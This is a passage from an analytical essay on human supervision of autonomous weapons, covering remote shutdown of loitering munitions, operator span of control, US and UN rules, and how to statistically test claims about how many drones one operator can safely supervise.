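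These averages make continuing look safer than it is. An enemy who jams the radio link often also jams satellite navigation, as Kyiv's defenders reportedly did, so drones may make more mistakes when no one can stop them. If one attack in 20 were wrong under jamming, the army would gain only 19 sound attacks for each wrong one. A shared fault could also make all the disconnected drones fail together.

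A compromise between the two would be to let a drone that loses contact finish attacking a target that a person has already approved, but not choose a new one. This keeps much of the military benefit when the link fails only near the end of an attack. It doesn't help an army that wants drones to search for targets deep inside a jammed area, and if the operator approved a bus by mistake, nobody can call off the attack once contact is lost.

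### Whether limits can replace supervision

Someone might argue that good limits make supervision unnecessary. A commander could choose an area with no civilians, a short flight and a narrow set of targets, then let the weapon operate unsupervised. Boredom and overload can weaken supervision but not limits, and some limits keep working under jamming. When a gun has only seconds to stop a missile, limits may protect people better than a supervisor who has no time to judge.

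But a commander can set limits only for what they expect. Civilians may flee into an empty area, soldiers may surrender, or a ceasefire may begin. The longer the weapon flies, the more likely such a change becomes. At a hypothetical rate of one civilian vehicle every five hours on average, the chance of at least one entering the area is about 3% during the Switchblade's 10-minute flight and 83% during the Harpy NG's nine-hour flight.

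Limits can therefore replace supervision on a short flight over an area that the commander has just checked, but they are a poor substitute on a long one. They also cap the damage but don't prevent it, since a drone with one warhead, a small area and a 10-minute timer can still destroy a bus.

### Software that monitors the units

Software could monitor every unit continuously and alert the operator to faults. In the worked example, cutting the time to notice a fault from 15 seconds to 5 would raise the margin from 12 seconds to 22. The control-room trials by Porat and colleagues showed that alerts can save this much time when the fault appears in a measurement.

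The main danger is that the monitor makes the same mistakes as the drone. If both use the same camera and learned from similar pictures, both may classify the bus as a truck. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the faults it can recognise, but half of all faults come from errors it shares with the drone. It then catches only 45% of all faults, and a test that leaves out the shared errors would still give 90%.

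Operators may also watch less closely once they have a monitor. In one of the Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people missed a routing error after a series of correct results. Suppose an operator without a monitor misses 30% of faults, and a monitor flags 45% of all faults, leaving the operator to find the other 55%. If the operator now misses 60% of those, both miss 33% of all faults, slightly more than the operator missed alone. If the operator stayed as attentive as before, both would miss only 16.5%.

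Letting the monitor hold fire by itself would remove the operator's delay altogether but cause more needless stops. The monitor should not have authority to resume an attack, because one error could then both cause a wrong attack and cancel the operator's stop.

A monitor is most useful when it relies on information that the drone doesn't use. For example, it could compare the drone's position and heading with a map of hospitals and schools. This might stop an attack on a school that the drone had classified as a barracks from camera images, but it would not protect a bus on an open road.

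## What military rules require and how a claimed number can be tested

The US directive on autonomous weapons, the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI and the UN draft of December 2025 all require or recommend some way of deactivating a weapon. None of them sets a maximum number of units per operator or a time within which a stop must work. They leave the number of units to whoever buys or commands the weapons.

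### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to prevent "unacceptable" damage, even when the weapon has malfunctioned, but it does not define "unacceptable". To apply the requirement to the worked example, someone has to decide that hitting a bus is unacceptable and that the stop therefore has to take effect within 60 seconds.

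The directive is more specific about design. Trained operators must be able to easily understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This last rule helps with a drone that strays or takes too long, but not with one that attacks a bus inside the permitted area.

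The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error, jamming and faulty interaction between people and machines, as well as broken machinery. If an operator supervising 20 drones reaches one too late, that could therefore count as a failure, as a software error does, and the armed services have to reduce such failures to an acceptable level. An official reviewing a weapon could demand evidence about how many weapons one operator can supervise on this basis, without any change to the rules. The directive also has one senior official oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy, and a limit on late stops would fit among them.

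Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against urgent or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people, though they still need testing and a legal review. The exemption makes sense for speed, but it relies on supervision during the attacks that leave a crew the least time to supervise. Limiting it to objects helps less than it seems to, since the Patriot crews of 2003 also believed they were aiming at missiles.

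The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, pointed out that the 2023 version again left this phrase unexplained. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government had defended "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. That is a good reason not to set the same ratio for a ship's gun and a loitering munition, but a much weaker reason not to require a tested ratio for each.

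### What the international texts add

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree they should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This wording closely follows one of the Pentagon's AI principles, so it adds little for an American commander, though it may matter more in countries without a directive of their own.

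The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years on a draft known as the rolling text. Under the December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can call back would meet this provision if it destroyed itself after failing to find a target. The draft gives no figure for "timely".

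The same draft recommends realistic simulations and measures against automation bias, as well as limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. A limit on attacks can protect people even when the operator is slow. The faulty gun described earlier made four wrong attacks before a stop could take effect. If it had needed fresh approval after every two attacks, it would have made only two. But the limit applies to each weapon separately, so one operator's 20 drones, allowed one attack each, could still make 20 wrong attacks.

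By the last week of talks, which ended on 4 September 2026, the version under discussion no longer mentioned the number of attacks. Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted that mention restored, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC also noted that the measures in the text set no precise thresholds, for example for how large an area a weapon may operate in or for how long.

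The experts adopted a final text by consensus. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, the group's Dutch chair presented it to governments. He listed a definition of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility, but did not mention a ratio of units to operators. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. In Spain, Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reported that the text defined autonomous weapons but weakened control over them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also criticized the text but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

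On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva decided to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draw them up, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they left open whether the rules will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. An army choosing a span of control now has no number from Geneva to use, and may not get one when the experts' two years end in 2028.

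### Rules that do contain numbers

Under rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced for small civilian drones in 2016, a person may pilot only one at a time. The agency can waive this limit, and has done so for light shows in which one pilot supervises hundreds of drones. These drones follow routes that the company has programmed and checked in advance, over an area it keeps clear of people. The limit of one is not based on a finding about human attention, and it is probably too strict for many drones. It is useful mainly because anyone who wants to fly more must first make a safety case. Armies could set a different limit and still require a safety case for exceeding it.

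In the UN convention, governments have also agreed on a measurable standard for how reliably one kind of weapon must stop being dangerous. Under the convention's 1996 rules on mines, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A standard for remote shutdown would be harder to check, because a manufacturer can test a mine's timer thousands of times without an operator, but a test of remote shutdown has to include one, who may be tired, busy or looking at another drone.

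### Whether people must be able to intervene

In the September debate, governments disagreed about what a person must still be able to do after activating a weapon.

Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage. It wanted the text to present the measures of control as examples of useful tools, not as requirements. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could probably not intervene meaningfully. Canada took a middle position, that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. At the later United Nations meeting, Russia supported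 human control but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods.

Norway replied that approval before activation is sometimes enough but not always. The laws of war require constant care to spare civilians, so commanders have to reassess an attack as circumstances change and be able to apply the new judgement to the weapon. Norway stressed that this does not mean constant direct control. Pakistan distinguished between care, which is how a person behaves, and capacity, which is what a person can do. If a rule only requires care, a diligent commander can satisfy it with a weapon that nobody can restrain. The same applies to span of control, because an operator with 50 drones may be extremely careful and still be unable to stop one that needs to be stopped.

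Campaigners want to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also objects to the removal of a passage requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without such control. By September, more than 70 states supported using the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had joined a statement to that effect. These states may not agree on how much intervention a treaty should require.

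The ICRC told the United Nations meeting that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It regards the measures in the text as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an ICRC statement during the November conference, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. The ICRC's position does not rule out a weapon without a remote stop if other limits keep its effects under control, as on a short flight over ground that the commander has just checked.

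These positions are closer than they sound. Norway does not expect a person to judge each incoming missile. Singapore's objection is convincing for a gun that must fire within a few seconds, but much less so for a loitering munition that may circle for nine hours. That gives a person plenty of time to intervene if they are watching few enough munitions.

### Deveraux's case for looking earlier

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should not fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. In his view, people are always in control of a weapon because they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He thinks the debate about the final moments of a strike misrepresents how much people are involved. He also argues that the existing directive explains how to get a weapon approved but gives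 commanders little guidance on when and how to use it.

He proposes four remedies. The military would train and certify the people who plan for or use these weapons. Commanders would authorise launches through the same kind of legal planning they use for other destructive munitions, and that authority would not be kept at unnecessarily high levels. Units would have to follow a checklist to set restrictions for each mission. After an unintended attack, investigators would report what went wrong, perhaps to a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

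This argument has considerable merit, because most decisions that determine whether civilians are in danger come before launch, and a plan that depends on intervention can't protect them if the enemy jams the link. Deveraux also shows that the United States has long used weapons that act without direct supervision, including mines.

But planning cannot deal with a fault that nobody foresaw. A certified commander can approve a lawful plan with sensible restrictions, and the drone can still mistake a bus for an army truck. A remote stop is for cases like this, when the weapon does something other than what people intended through its design, tasking and timing. Norway's and Pakistan's arguments apply here too. An investigation may prevent the next accident, but it cannot save the people on the bus. Mines are also an awkward precedent, because they went on killing people long after the fighting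 had ended, which is why governments agreed on rules for how they must deactivate themselves.

Parts of Deveraux's framework would make remote shutdown more reliable. A certificate could state how many units the holder may supervise, and the accident database could record every attempted shutdown and how long it took. His argument also suggests that a commander should accept only missions whose worst likely damage is tolerable without remote shutdown, unless there is evidence that it works with the planned number of units.

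### Planting faults

The most direct way to get that evidence is to plant faults that operators don't expect and count the stops that arrive before harm. The tester should first write down a claim specific enough to test, such as "one operator with standard training can supervise ten loitering munitions over a town, with a time to harm of 60 seconds, and will stop more than 99% of faulty attacks in time", rather than just "one operator can supervise ten drones".

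In a simulation, one drone classifies a bus as a truck and turns towards it without raising an alarm. Timing starts when the fault occurs, not when the operator first reacts. The trial counts as a failure if the operator does nothing, stops the wrong drone or sends the command too late, or if jamming blocks the command, since the drone hits the bus in every case. Recording the time for each step shows what needs to improve. If operators notice most faults within 15 seconds but take another 20 to select the drone, the army needs a better screen rather than more attentive operators.

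The tester also has to count needless stops. Otherwise, an operator who stopped every attack would get a perfect score for never missing a fault, but no army would use weapons this way. The tester should therefore set a maximum for needless stops before the trial begins.

The operators should be ordinary graduates of the training course, picked at random, and not people who helped build the system, as they were at Fort Campbell. They should work full shifts, because Mackworth's volunteers were already missing more signals after half an hour. Some faults should come late in the shift, during a handover or while the operator is busy with another drone. Some shifts should include jamming, and some should have several units fail at once.

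The hardest part of the test is making faults as rare as they are in real use. If one attack in 1,000 involves a fault, a tester would need about 300,000 attacks to see 300 faults. One operator supervising ten drones that each attack once a day would need 82 years to see that many. A more practical design would give 300 operators one shift each, with one fault at a random moment. To keep operators from expecting a fault in every shift, the tester could add 300 shifts without any.

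Even then, faults would be far more common in the test than in service, so operators would probably miss a larger share of real ones. One partial solution comes from airport security, where software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag so that screeners encounter occasional threats during normal work. An army could likewise add a simulated faulty drone to the operator's screen during routine unarmed patrols. It shouldn't do this in combat, where a simulated fault could distract the operator from a real one.

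### How many trials are enough

Suppose operators miss a share *p* of faults. The chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher miss rate makes it less likely still. A run of 300 trials without a miss therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rough rule, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after *n* trials without a miss is 3/*n*.

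| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Some of the trials described earlier had six pilots, and a perfect score from six pilots would be compatible with missing more than a third of all faults. In 300 trials, one miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to 1.6%, and five misses raise it to 3.5%. A tester who wants to allow one miss and still support a rate below 1% needs 473 trials, and has to decide this in advance, because adding trials after a miss until the result looks good enough would invalidate the stated confidence.

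A bad claim takes far fewer trials to expose. In the queueing example, an operator with ten units reached 32% of calls too late. If that were the true rate, ten trials would include at least one late stop 98% of the time. A buyer could run a small test in a few days and reject many poor systems before paying for a large test.

Manufacturers could fairly object that the large test is too strict. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the rate the standard allows, would complete 300 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. A test with more trials and a few allowed misses would reject fewer such systems but cost more. The army has to decide whether it would rather reject some good systems or accept some bad ones.

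The trials must also be independent. If ten operators each face 30 faults, the test has 300 trials, but the results depend heavily on which ten people took part. Suppose one operator in ten often misses faults. A random group of ten would include no such person 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the results would then look much better than they should. Testing 300 people once each avoids this problem. When one cause makes 20 drones fail together, the tester should count one trial and record how many drones struck, because all 20 outcomes depend on the same operator's decision.

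Averages over different conditions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose operators miss nothing in 270 trials with a clear link but miss 10 of 30 under jamming. The overall miss rate is 3.3%, but under jamming it is 33%. An army that expects jamming should care about the second figure. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of three conditions (normal operation, jamming and simultaneous faults), it would need about 300 trials without a miss per condition, or 900 in all.

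Few systems today would pass such a test for faults that raise no alarm. Even with two units, the illustrative operator reached about 3% of calls too late, which would mean around nine late stops in 300 trials. A lower standard may be reasonable where drones carry small warheads over empty ground. The commander should then state the miss rate they are accepting, rather than call the drones safe because someone can switch them off.

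### Signs of a weak claim

Buyers often see a manufacturer's results before they can run a test themselves. The table lists common kinds of evidence and what buyers should ask for in each case.

| Evidence offered | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Operators reported a comfortable workload | The share of faults they stopped before harm |
| One person commanded 100 drones | The number of people who helped, and what they did |
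| Operators stopped every fault | Whether they knew a fault was coming, and how many sound attacks they also stopped |
| The average stop took 20 seconds | The slowest stops, compared with the time to harm |
| Operators caught all engine and link failures | Results for wrong targets that raised no alarm |
| The trial lasted an hour over a clear link | Results for full shifts, jamming and several faults at once |

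A normal workload does not show that an operator will notice problems. Some of the Wing pilots who missed a weather report had a normal workload. Workload is still the most tempting substitute because it is easy to measure during any demonstration. Uncounted helpers can also change a ratio greatly. If one operator commands 100 drones while four colleagues watch the video and warn of problems, five people are supervising the drones, which makes 20 drones per person. A claim of 100 drones per operator would be accurate about who gave the commands but misleading about how many people an army needs to notice a fault.

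When the evidence for a ratio is weak, the buyer still doesn't know how often the stop arrives in time. The weakness doesn't prove that the ratio is wrong, since the company may have measured workload simply because its customer asked for that.

### When to test again

The Department of Defense directive requires further checks that critical safety features still work if the software changes after the first operational tests. New operating modes need their own tests. A weapon that has gone through the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An increase in units per operator is not on this list. If an army tested one operator with four drones and later assigned twelve, with the same software and mission, it might conclude that it needed no new review. The directive does call for monitoring changes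 in how a weapon is used, and assigning more units to each operator ought to count as one.

Other changes can make an old result useless even if the number of units stays the same. Faster drones leave the operator less time. New target-recognition software may make errors that operators have not learned to spot. If the weapons move from an empty border to a town, operators have more to check before each decision. Even with the same weapon, a new screen, a shorter training course or a longer shift can change how many faults operators catch.

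Frequent software updates make this testing difficult. The directive requires that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, which is sensible because a known error should not stay in service for months. But an army that updated its software every week and ran 300 trials each time would need 15,600 trials a year. Developers can automate some of the work by replaying recorded missions to see whether the new software repeats old mistakes, but this will not show whether operators notice new ones.

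A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the full test only after changes that affect target selection, speed, alerts, the operator's screen or the stop command. After an urgent correction to one of these, the army could assign fewer weapons to each operator and run about 60 trials before using the weapon again. If operators missed nothing, the trials would support a miss rate below 5%, and the army could keep the lower number until it finished the full test. The army would also need a new test when the enemy changed tactics, because a new decoy or jammer can make the old result unreliable even if the weapon hasn't changed.
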